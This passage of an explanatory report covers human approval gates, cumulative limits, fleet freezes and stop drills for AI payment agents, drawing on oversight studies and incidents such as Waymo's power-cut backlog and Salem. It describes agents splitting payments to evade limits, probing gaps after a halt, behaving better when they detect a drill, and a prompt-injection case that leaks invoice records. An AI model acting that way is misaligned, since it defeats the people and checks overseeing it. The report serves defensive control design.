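| Nothing beforehand, with review afterward | No delay | Too late for anything irreversible |
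| One exact action, by two people | One mistaken or dishonest approver is not enough | Delay, and twice the staff time |

A person who reviews a whole plan can catch a problem that no single call reveals, such as the leak in Tallam's example, where an agent reads a confidential document and then emails outsiders. But a plan to "pay the outstanding supplier bills" contains no amounts or account numbers. Wu and colleagues do not count approval of a plan as approval of the final action, because the action can differ materially from the plan. A deployer can combine approval of plans with approval of individual calls by having a person approve the plan, letting the gateway refuse calls outside it, and still holding each large payment for its own sign-off.

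Approving a class of actions, such as "pay this supplier's monthly bills up to $3,000 until December", is more like changing a policy than approving a single action. The firm should therefore set an end date and a limit on the total, and scrutinize the approval as closely as any other loosening of policy. Wu and colleagues leave such permissions out of their basic design.

Reviewing actions afterward works well when staff can easily reverse them. For example, a clerk might check the agent's sorting of receipts once a week.

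Two-person approval applies an old security principle called separation of privilege, under which no single credential is enough to authorize an action. Tallam uses the principle to stop one agent from combining permissions that are dangerous together. For human approval, the gateway would require signatures on the same hash from two different accounts, neither belonging to the employee who requested the payment. Any change to the call would cancel both signatures. The second check may become a formality if the second approver knows the first has approved, so the gateway should hide each answer until both are in.

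Requiring two signatures makes delays more likely. If each approver is available 90% of the time and their absences are unrelated, two named approvers are both available only 81% of the time. Letting any two of four people sign raises that to 99.6%.

A second AI model can help by filtering requests, but it does not provide human approval. When Pan and Hou removed the reviewing model from their platform, the rate of risky operations that went ahead without review rose from 0.5% to 6.3%. Removing a reviewer would raise this rate almost by definition, because it measures missing reviews rather than harm.

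### Small payments that add up

An agent can get around a limit on single payments by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. With a limit of $2,000, it could pay the $40,000 bill in 25 installments of $1,600 and never need approval. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because an agent whose large payment is waiting for approval may look for another way to finish its task. *Agent-First Tool API* explicitly lets a waiting agent plan alternatives. The gateway should therefore mark the invoice as pending and refuse any other payment toward it.

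The general answer is a cumulative limit. The gateway holds a payment if

this payment + earlier unapproved payments to the same payee in the past 30 days > $5,000.

The first three installments come to $4,800, and the gateway holds the fourth. The agent could get around the per-payee limit by sending each installment to a different account, so the firm also needs a limit for each agent. If that limit is $10,000 a day across all payees, the gateway lets six installments through and holds the seventh. A limit for the whole fleet covers cases where several agents each pay a share.

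The $10,000 limit should apply to a rolling 24-hour period. If the total instead resets at midnight, an agent can pay almost $10,000 just before midnight and the same again just after. The gateway must also reserve the amount of each payment as soon as it allows it, or two simultaneous payments could each appear to fit under the limit.

*Agenra* checks approval and cumulative limits separately. A person's approval of a call does not raise the quota, and a failed call still uses up part of it. If this rule were applied strictly, an agent with a cap of $20,000 a day could not make the $40,000 payment even after a person approved it. The firm could set a separate, higher cap for approved payments, which would also limit the damage from a careless or corrupt approver.

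Financial harm is easy to add up, unlike other kinds. An agent might copy a customer database 50 records at a time, or gain one minor permission after another. Counting records or permissions catches these cases only if someone thought to set up the count beforehand, so Tallam's design keeps a record of the whole session.

### The dispute over the Berkeley profile

In February 2026 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published a risk-management profile for AI agents that extends the general AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) called the profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind but argued that its controls would not work on real agents.

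The criticism of human oversight concerns recommendation Map 3.5, which calls for checkpoints when an agent has run unsupervised for a certain time, made a certain number of calls to outside services, or asked for something beyond its scope. The critic calls these checkpoints retrospective because agents plan, call tools and delegate in one continuous run, so the important decisions have already happened by the time a count triggers a checkpoint. The critic proposes a gate, from their own catalog of 48 controls, that requires a person's authorization before the agent takes specified actions.

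Counting an agent's calls helps catch runaway loops but is a poor guide to how dangerous the next call is. If the invoice agent's checkpoint comes after 50 calls and the $40,000 payment is the third call, a person reviews the payment after the money has gone.

The criticism is too broad as a description of the whole profile. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the profile also calls for human approval of any external communication, mandatory human review triggered by high-risk actions, and validation of an agent's plans before it carries them out. Requiring approval before a message is sent is the kind of gate demanded in the critique.

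Other parts of the profile are less clear. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's recommendations to assess companies against them. Two of these are defining points in an agent's workflow "where human oversight is required" and automatically flagging high-risk or novel behavior for human review. Neither specifies whether the agent must wait for the person before acting. A firm could satisfy both with a weekly report on payments already made, so the critique identifies a real gap for anyone who uses the profile as a checklist.

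An agent's program carries out each tool call individually, so a gateway can hold any one of them. The argument that agents do not act in separate steps is therefore weaker. If a gateway could not hold individual calls, the critic's own gate would fail too. The argument is stronger for an agent that runs scripts, because a whole script counts as one call.

Shutdown has a similar limit, according to the critique, because killing one agent does not stop the sub-agents it has started. PPC Land reports that the profile covers partial and complete shutdowns, safeguards against agents that circumvent a shutdown, and procedures before reactivation. Each item on a deployer's checklist, whatever its source, should specify which program holds the action and what evidence is needed to release it.

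### Approvals during a global freeze

An approved payment can still go out during a freeze that stops only the agents, because the gateway has stored the complete call and no longer needs the agent to make the payment. Suppose the firm freezes its fleet at 2 p.m. and the finance director, unaware of the freeze, approves the $40,000 payment at 2:05. In a badly designed system, the approval releases the stored call and the money goes out.

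The gateway prevents this by checking the halt flag one last time just before it sends a call. What else the gateway should do depends on how far the payment has gone.

| State of the payment when the freeze begins | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Waiting for an answer | Keep the record but accept no approval |
| Approved but not sent | Cancel the approval |
| Sent to the bank | Treat it as an in-flight action and ask the bank to stop it |

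Approval and cancellation may arrive at almost the same moment. Wu and colleagues put all changes to a permit in a single sequence. If the cancellation comes first, the gateway refuses the payment. If the payment comes first, it uses up the permit, and the later cancellation has no effect. All 100 tests of cancellations racing payments ended in a valid state. The log then records which payments the firm still has to follow up with the bank.

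A large firm may not have a reliable list of its outstanding approvals, but it can cancel them without one if each is tied to a policy version. Under the rules of Wu and colleagues, an approval lapses when the policy version changes, so a firm could issue the freeze as a new policy version. Every gateway that had received the new version would then reject all earlier approvals. Zhu and Wang's numbered epochs could be used the same way.

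An ordinary approver should not be able to override the freeze, since authority to approve a payment does not include authority to restart an agent. If urgent bills can still be paid during the freeze, each one needs a new approval from someone who knows about the emergency. Canceled approvals should stay canceled when the freeze ends. Wu and colleagues provide no way to revive a revoked permit, and whatever caused the freeze may also have misled the approver. For example, a compromised agent may have altered the supplier's records.

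## How well human approvers catch bad actions

A gateway can hold a $40,000 payment until someone approves it, but if the approver does not notice that the invoice is forged, the money still goes to the forger. How much sign-off helps therefore depends on how often approvers miss bad actions. Several experiments in 2026 measured this for AI agents, and older research on pilots and doctors helps explain the results.

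### Approval rates and error rates

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so even a careful user would have approved nearly all of them.

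Suppose an approver receives 1,000 payment requests, 10 of them forged, and approves 970. The 30 refusals could include all 10 forgeries or none of them, and the approval rate would be 97% either way.

Hospitals have the same problem with software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues also had reviewers judge whether overrides were appropriate. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney-related alerts. The reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney-related ones.

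Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they do not approve everything by reflex. Users may also reject plans more often because plans contain more to disagree with.

### Tests with known bad actions

An experimenter can measure how often approvers miss bad actions only by including requests that are known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

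Anthropic published this result while announcing that an automated check would replace most prompts, so the low figure helped its case. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a deleted file would have done them no harm. An accounts manager who approves a few large payments a day with the firm's money would probably do better.

Other experiments found higher catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved or blocked every action themselves stopped 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Some of the apparent misses may have been deliberate, since 88% of these participants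 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only 32% approved the lounge pass.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the bad requests.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested a related skill, accepting or correcting an agent's finished work. Each of 36 programmers completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking approvers how sure they are would not have identified most of the bad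 decisions.

| Test | How common the bad cases were | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One command in a session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, most informative display | 6 of 12 requests | 76% |

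Approvers caught the smallest share of bad requests in the test where such requests were rarest. The tests differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but deployers should be wary of applying the higher catch rates to an agent whose requests are almost always fine.

### Why approvers miss them

One reason approvers miss bad actions is habituation. People stop reading closely after they have said yes dozens of times without consequence. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

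Approval fatigue, the wearing down of attention by repeated requests, can also lead people to turn the requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff who used its coding agent allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent's actions to go ahead automatically. A deployer can stop employees from turning requests off by keeping the approval rules in a gateway they cannot reconfigure, but employees may then approve everything by hand just as quickly.

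Even an attentive approver can lack the context needed to catch a bad action. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file and then ask for approval to send it to the auditor. Because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, an approver who sees only this last request cannot tell that it breaks the user's instruction.

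Time pressure makes it harder to look for such context. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into making the repair, so the difference overstates how much more checking they did.

People also tend to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the other instruments contradicted, students followed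 it about 65% of the time. A person approving an invoice agent's actions may defer to it in the same way after it has been right for months.

Warnings do not reliably help people notice that an agent is compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people working with compromised agents. Only 8.6% noticed a problem when the screen showed a fixed risk notice, and 25% did when an alert interrupted them. Some who noticed nothing said the warnings had made them trust the system more.

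Expertise helps in some settings. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. In the study by Li and colleagues, technical professionals noticed slightly fewer problems than other participants. For approving payments, knowing the firm's suppliers is probably more useful than knowing about AI.

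Approvers may also disagree about what counts as bad. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) had reviewers label 125 actions by coding agents as risky or not. Their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If a firm never specifies which payments its approvers should refuse, they will give inconsistent answers even when they read carefully.

An approver can be blamed for a decision they had no real control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A clerk with eight seconds per payment and no access to the purchase orders cannot detect a forgery, but the log will still show that the clerk approved the payment. Fear of blame may also lead the clerk to refuse anything unusual, or to follow the agent's recommendation because that is easier to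 defend.

### Waiting for an approver

An approver who reviews a request in 2 minutes on average can handle 30 an hour, but the queue becomes long well before that limit. The simplest standard model assumes that requests arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around their average, and that one person takes requests in order. The average wait before a review begins is then

wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u),

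where u is the fraction of the approver's time spent reviewing. At 20 requests an hour, u is 2/3 and the wait is 4 minutes. At 28 an hour, u is 14/15 and the wait is 28 minutes.

| Arrangement | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 20 requests an hour, one approver, 2-minute reviews | 4 minutes |
| 28 requests an hour, one approver, 2-minute reviews | 28 minutes |
| 28 requests an hour, one approver, 1-minute reviews | 53 seconds |
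| 28 requests an hour, two approvers sharing the queue, 2-minute reviews | 33 seconds |

The third row shows why busy approvers hurry. By spending half as long on each request, one person can cut everyone's wait from 28 minutes to under a minute. Colleagues notice the shorter wait at once, but a missed forgery may not be discovered for months. Adding a second approver shortens the wait even more without shortening the reviews, but the firm has to pay for someone who will be idle about half the time.

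The formula gives an average for requests that arrive independently and at a steady rate. If 60 requests arrive together, a single approver won't start on the last one for nearly two hours. Agents can easily produce such a burst, because a single event may prompt all of them to request approval.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may send a remote worker a request to confirm that the chosen course is the safest. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog.

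Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's public utilities regulator that some traffic signals were out by noon, without notable trouble for the cars. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the cars drove on by themselves. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, so not all of them reflect the approval backlog.

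*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times to report the backlog and spent most of that time on hold, including much of one 53-minute call.

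Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one for every 43 vehicles, but the ratio does not measure how busy the assistants are. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a US senator questioned seven companies and none disclosed how often their remote staff step in.

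Even with more assistants, the streets might not have cleared quickly, because some robotaxis were blocking others. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may have to release these cars in a certain order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo wrote that it had set its confirmation rules cautiously when its service was new, and was revising them for its present size. It added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also now mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests and one human judgment about the region replaces many about single intersections.

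A firm could group related approval requests from its invoice agent and check them together. If a large supplier with 60 open invoices changes banks, every invoice may go to an approver because the account is new. The firm could hold them all while one person phones the supplier to confirm the change. The call takes less time than 60 separate reviews and is more likely to expose a fraud.

### When the second approver relies on the first

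A firm might require two signatures because it expects each approver to miss some bad payments. If each misses 30% and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%.

Suppose instead that the second approver simply accepts the first one's answer half the time and checks properly the other half. The share that gets through is then

0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.195, or 19.5%.

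A second approver catches about a third of the bad actions that the first approver missed, half as many as they would if they always checked. Hiding the first approver's decision from the second prevents these skipped checks, but it does not help when both approvers trust the same misleading preview or rely on the same agent.

In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that pairs sharing an automated aid were as likely as individuals to overlook events the aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions.

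In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check, itself a language model, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers would have caught 13.6% of those 116, or about 16, if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. They caught six, so the commands that got past the software seem to have been harder for people to recognize too. Requiring approval from both the testers and the software would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

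### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues more broadly against relying on human approvers. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that staff be free to override the algorithm, and others require that the human contribution be meaningful.

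Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they often accept bad advice from an algorithm and are often wrong when they overrule it. The policies may then do harm by making a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt and by shifting responsibility from the agency and its supplier to the staff at the end of the process. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review that justification before the agency adopted the algorithm.

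A defender of sign-off can reply that many decisions about agents are easier to check than the ones Green had in mind. An approver can often find out whether a supplier's account number matches the one in its contract, while an official reviewing a prediction that someone will commit a crime cannot look up the right answer. The experiments show that people catch some bad actions, and that the information they receive affects how many they catch. Even the testers who caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands stopped 143 that would have gone ahead without a check.

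The reply works only if the firm would have set the same limits on its agent without an approver. If managers raise the agent's payment limit from $2,000 to $100,000 because "a person approves everything", the firm could be worse off with a weak approver than with the $2,000 limit and no approver. So Green's demand for evidence is reasonable for private deployers too. A firm should measure how many bad requests its own approvers catch before it relies on sign-off.

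### Fewer requests and better displays

The obvious remedy for fatigue is to send reviewers fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats a reviewer's attention as a budget and contrasts a system that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500. The argument is plausible, but the paper's results come from modeling rather than from observing people at work.

Yan's experiment was less encouraging. In one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent people the other 10 of the 18, including all seven that went too far. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 for those who ruled on all 18, but blocked only 53.9% of the actions that went too far. Eighteen actions may be too few for fatigue to build up, so sending fewer requests could still help someone who would otherwise see hundreds.

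Another group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of requests to 10.9, but participants blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were then asked about. Yan assigned some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized, but it suggests that writing a rule about spending does not make people stricter about individual purchases.

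There is better evidence for changing what the approver sees. Hossain and colleagues compared four displays, each used by 20 people.

| Display | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Inputs, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
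| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the auditor example, the last display states that the attachment came from raw invoice records and links to the events that prove it. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The gain from organizing them is uncertain, because the 95% interval for that comparison runs from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 4. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with each of the last two displays.

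The better display also led people to refuse more good requests. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are bad, approvers who saw it instead of the short description would refuse about three more bad requests and about 58 more good ones. That tradeoff is well worth it for $40,000 payments, since a wrongly refused supplier can complain and get paid later. It might not be worth it for routine file edits.

### Planted requests, reasons and rotation

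A firm can measure how often its approvers miss bad requests by planting some. The gateway must block a planted action even if an approver accepts it. Anthropic changed only the text the tester saw, so approving a planted request never ran anything dangerous. If approvers catch 35 of 50 planted forgeries, their true catch rate is probably between 56% and 81%, provided the forgeries resemble real ones.

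It is less clear whether planted requests also keep people alert. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could account for some of the gain. Visible failures had a shorter effect. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the results suggest that an occasional test will not keep approvers alert for a week, and that telling them what they missed is at least as important as testing them.

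Only indirect evidence supports requiring approvers to write a reason. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A text box that accepts "looks fine" doesn't create that expectation. The gateway could instead require a fact that the approver has to look up, such as the last four digits of the account number in the supplier's contract. This makes a forged account harder to miss, but it lengthens reviews and therefore the queue.

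Rotating approvers might limit habituation. The drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that shifts should end well before the fiftieth request, though the test did not measure whether a break restores attention. Even fresh testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands, so rotation alone could not have made that approval step reliable.

### Screening requests by machine

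Automated screening has the strongest results, although much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product it tested. Its auto mode gives a language model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but withholds the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence the model's decision. In an early evaluation, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

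Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

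The share of dangerous actions a screen blocks depends on whether it refuses the actions it flags or sends them to a person for approval. A screen that flags 89% of dangerous actions blocks 89% of them if it refuses them outright. If it instead sends them to a person who recognizes 60% of the dangerous ones, only about 53% (0.89 × 0.6) are blocked, because approvers release the dangerous actions they don't recognize. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged every unwanted action, and people approved 46% of them.

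Some blocks are mistakes, so a firm has to let someone release blocked actions. When Claude Code blocks an action, it first returns a refusal to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code refers the decision to the user. For the invoice agent, a clerk could release a blocked $40 payment, but a blocked $40,000 payment would need new evidence from outside the agent, such as a call to the supplier on a number already on file.

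## Testing a stop and the record of stops in real incidents

A firm can plant forged invoices to measure how often its approvers miss one. It has even more reason to test its halt, which may sit unused for years. If the invoice agent's payment tool breaks, a supplier complains within days, but the firm may not discover a broken halt until an emergency.

### Two failed breakers at Salem

A stop can succeed even when part of the mechanism is broken, and the failure may go unnoticed. On February 22, 1983, the protection system at the Salem 1 nuclear reactor in New Jersey detected low water in a steam generator and signaled for an automatic shutdown. Opening either of two circuit breakers would have cut the power that held the control rods out of the core, but both stayed closed. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an operator stopped the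 reactor by hand about three seconds later. Investigators concentrated on the manual stop and missed the breaker failure. The plant restarted, and on February 25 both breakers failed again. That time the manual stop came after 25 seconds.

The manual control worked because it operated a second release device on each breaker, while the automatic signal went only to a device whose latch had jammed. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. One breaker at the plant had failed the same way twice before, according to NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983). Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* adds that control room displays and computer data had recorded the double failure on February 22, but workers did not realize it had happened. The NRC fined the plant's owners $850,000. According to Houston, in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at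 Salem Unit 1*, the owners proposed tests every 31 days for the device that had jammed.

A deployer can easily make the same mistake. If staff halt the invoice agent at the gateway and cancel its bank key a few seconds later, the payments stop, but nobody knows whether the gateway's halt worked. After every real stop, staff should find out which mechanism took effect and whether any other failed.

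### The probability of failure on demand

Safety engineers rate a rarely used stop by its average probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define this as the average probability that a safety function cannot respond when needed. They also interpret it as the average share of the time between tests during which the function does not work.

Suppose hidden failures occur at random at a rate of λ a year, and staff run a test every T years that finds every failure, which they then repair. Engineers call this a *proof test*. On average, a failure occurs halfway between two tests and stays hidden for T/2 years, so the stop is out of action for a fraction of the time equal to about

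λT/2.

If the gateway's halt develops a hidden failure once every five years on average (0.2 a year) and is tested yearly, the probability that it fails when someone needs it is about 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.10. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.008. The formula, λT ÷ 2, is an approximation that works while the failure rate (λ) times the test interval (T) is small; the exact figure for yearly tests is 0.094.

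The firm could also add a second channel, such as a direct line to the bank for blocking the agent's account. Some failures will affect both channels at once. If β is the share of failures that do, and the firm tests both channels at the same time, the formula in Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg*, a paper from a maker of industrial safety systems, gives

(1 − β)²λ²T²/3 + βλT/2.

With yearly tests and β at 10%, the two terms are 0.0108 and 0.0100, for a total of about 0.02. Shared failures make up a tenth of all failures but contribute about half of the total. With monthly tests, they contribute more than 90%. A third channel of the same kind would probably have the same weakness, so it would not help much. At Salem, for example, the same poor maintenance had worn both breakers.

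The timing of the tests also matters. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) distinguishes testing all channels together from staggering the tests. If the firm tests one channel in January and the other in July, and checks both whenever one fails, it finds any shared failure within six months. Staggering the tests this way lowers the result from 0.02 to about 0.012 without any extra tests.

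These figures assume a proof test finds every fault. Yokogawa's formula has a separate term for faults the test misses, which accumulate over the system's whole life. If a monthly test misses 10% of faults and the system runs for three years, the probability for a single channel is about 0.04, nearly five times the figure for a complete test. Setting the halt flag and reading it back would be an incomplete test, because it does not show whether the bank still accepts a payment.

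| Arrangement, with 0.2 hidden failures a year in each channel | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 0.10 |
| One channel, monthly test that misses 10% of faults | 0.04 |
| Two channels, both tested once a year on the same day | 0.02 |
| Two channels, each tested once a year, six months apart | 0.012 |
| One channel, monthly test | 0.008 |
| Two channels, both tested monthly on the same day | 0.0009 |

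### Software errors and adaptive agents

The formula suits a latch that wears out better than software with a bug. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that the average measure is mainly for hardware, and models software with a probability of failure that is the same at every demand. A programming error is present from the first day and does not become more likely to cause a failure over time. Repeating the same test every month will not find an error that the test does not reach.

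Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an error of this kind in its kill switch for years. The switch disables misbehaving traffic rules, and staff had used it successfully several times. On December 5, 2025, they applied it for the first time to a rule that runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code tried to read the rule's result and crashed. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for 28% of the web traffic it serves.

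A deployer should therefore test stops under varied conditions. Staff might halt an agent that is halfway through a payment, then one that has started sub-agents, then one of a newly added type. They should also test again after any change to the gateway, the tools or the agents' permissions, even if no test is scheduled. Even a good record is limited evidence of reliability. If a stop has the same chance of failing each time, twelve successful drills in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability as high as 22%.

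With an adaptive agent, testers also can't assume that the stop's failures are unrelated to when it is needed. A halt may lead the agent to a gap it never used in normal service. The agent may also behave better in a drill if its input reveals the drill. To avoid relying on the agent's behavior, staff can give a simple test program the agent's credentials and have it try every known route to a payment after the halt.

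### A drill for 200 agents

A drill for the firm with 200 agents could have three stages. In the first, before the halt, staff give the agents harmless jobs with real effects, such as one-cent payments to an account the firm owns. The test includes at least one sub-agent, one scheduled job and one slow bank transfer, because these are the most likely to continue after a halt.

| Stage | What staff do | What should happen |
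|---|---|---|
| One agent | Halt the invoice agent while it is making payments | Its payments and those of its sub-agents stop, and the other agents carry on |
| Whole fleet | Order a global freeze while every agent is busy | Every agent stops, and every enforcement point confirms |
| Control service | Disconnect it without ordering a freeze | Each agent loses its authority when its lease runs out |

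In the third stage, staff should also try to order a freeze while the control service is down, for example by phoning the bank. When they reconnect the service, they should check that the freeze still holds and that the agents do not all restart at once.

One of the three numbers each stage produces is the count of *late actions*, which are actions that agents start after the stop order goes out. If the agents together start 10 actions a second and the freeze takes 4 seconds to reach the last gateway, there should be no more than about 40 late actions. If the bank and other services recorded 55, at least 15 probably took a route that the freeze does not cover.

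*Unconfirmed agents* are those for which no enforcement point has confirmed the stop, and staff count them as still running.

The *time to the last effect* runs from the start of the freeze until the last payment or message takes effect at an outside service. Suppose the freeze begins at 10:00 and a transfer issued at 9:59 goes through at 10:47. The time to the last effect is 47 minutes, even though the gateways refused everything after 4 seconds.

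Timing only the software would leave out much of the delay. A drill report could separate the steps, as Cloudflare's account of its outage does.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Staff apply the kill switch |
| 08:48 | The change has reached every server |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Staff reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

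The change took a minute to send out and a minute to reverse, but 21 minutes passed between the alerts and the reversal. A deployer should therefore run some drills unannounced, including at night, to test whether the staff on duty can identify the problem, reach someone authorized to order a freeze and find the right key.

The lesson from Salem is to test each channel separately. In one run, staff set the gateway's halt flag but leave the agent's bank key active. In another, they leave the gateway open and cancel a test key at the bank. If they did both at once, a working channel could hide a failure in the other.

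Drills interrupt work. If each idle agent costs $5 an hour, freezing 200 agents for ten minutes costs about $167, so switching from yearly to monthly drills adds about $1,800 a year. If the firm needs one real stop a year and a failed stop costs $100,000, the switch saves about $9,000 a year on average, based on the λT/2 formula.

A drill can also cause an outage, as Cloudflare's kill switch did. Cloudflare normally releases changes gradually, but its kill switch uses a system that reaches every server within seconds. An emergency stop needs that speed, though a firm can try each new kind of stop on a few agents at a quiet time before including the whole fleet. Cloudflare also plans to let traffic through when a configuration file is corrupt, but a payment gateway should still fail closed.

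### What an auditor should ask to see

A written shutdown procedure is weak evidence that a stop works. The NRC review after Salem went well beyond the breakers themselves, covering verification tests, maintenance procedures, operator training, the review that follows each shutdown and how quickly the plant reported events. An auditor of an agent fleet could ask for similar material:

- The list of routes from the agents to payments and other effects, and the bank's own list of active keys to compare it with.
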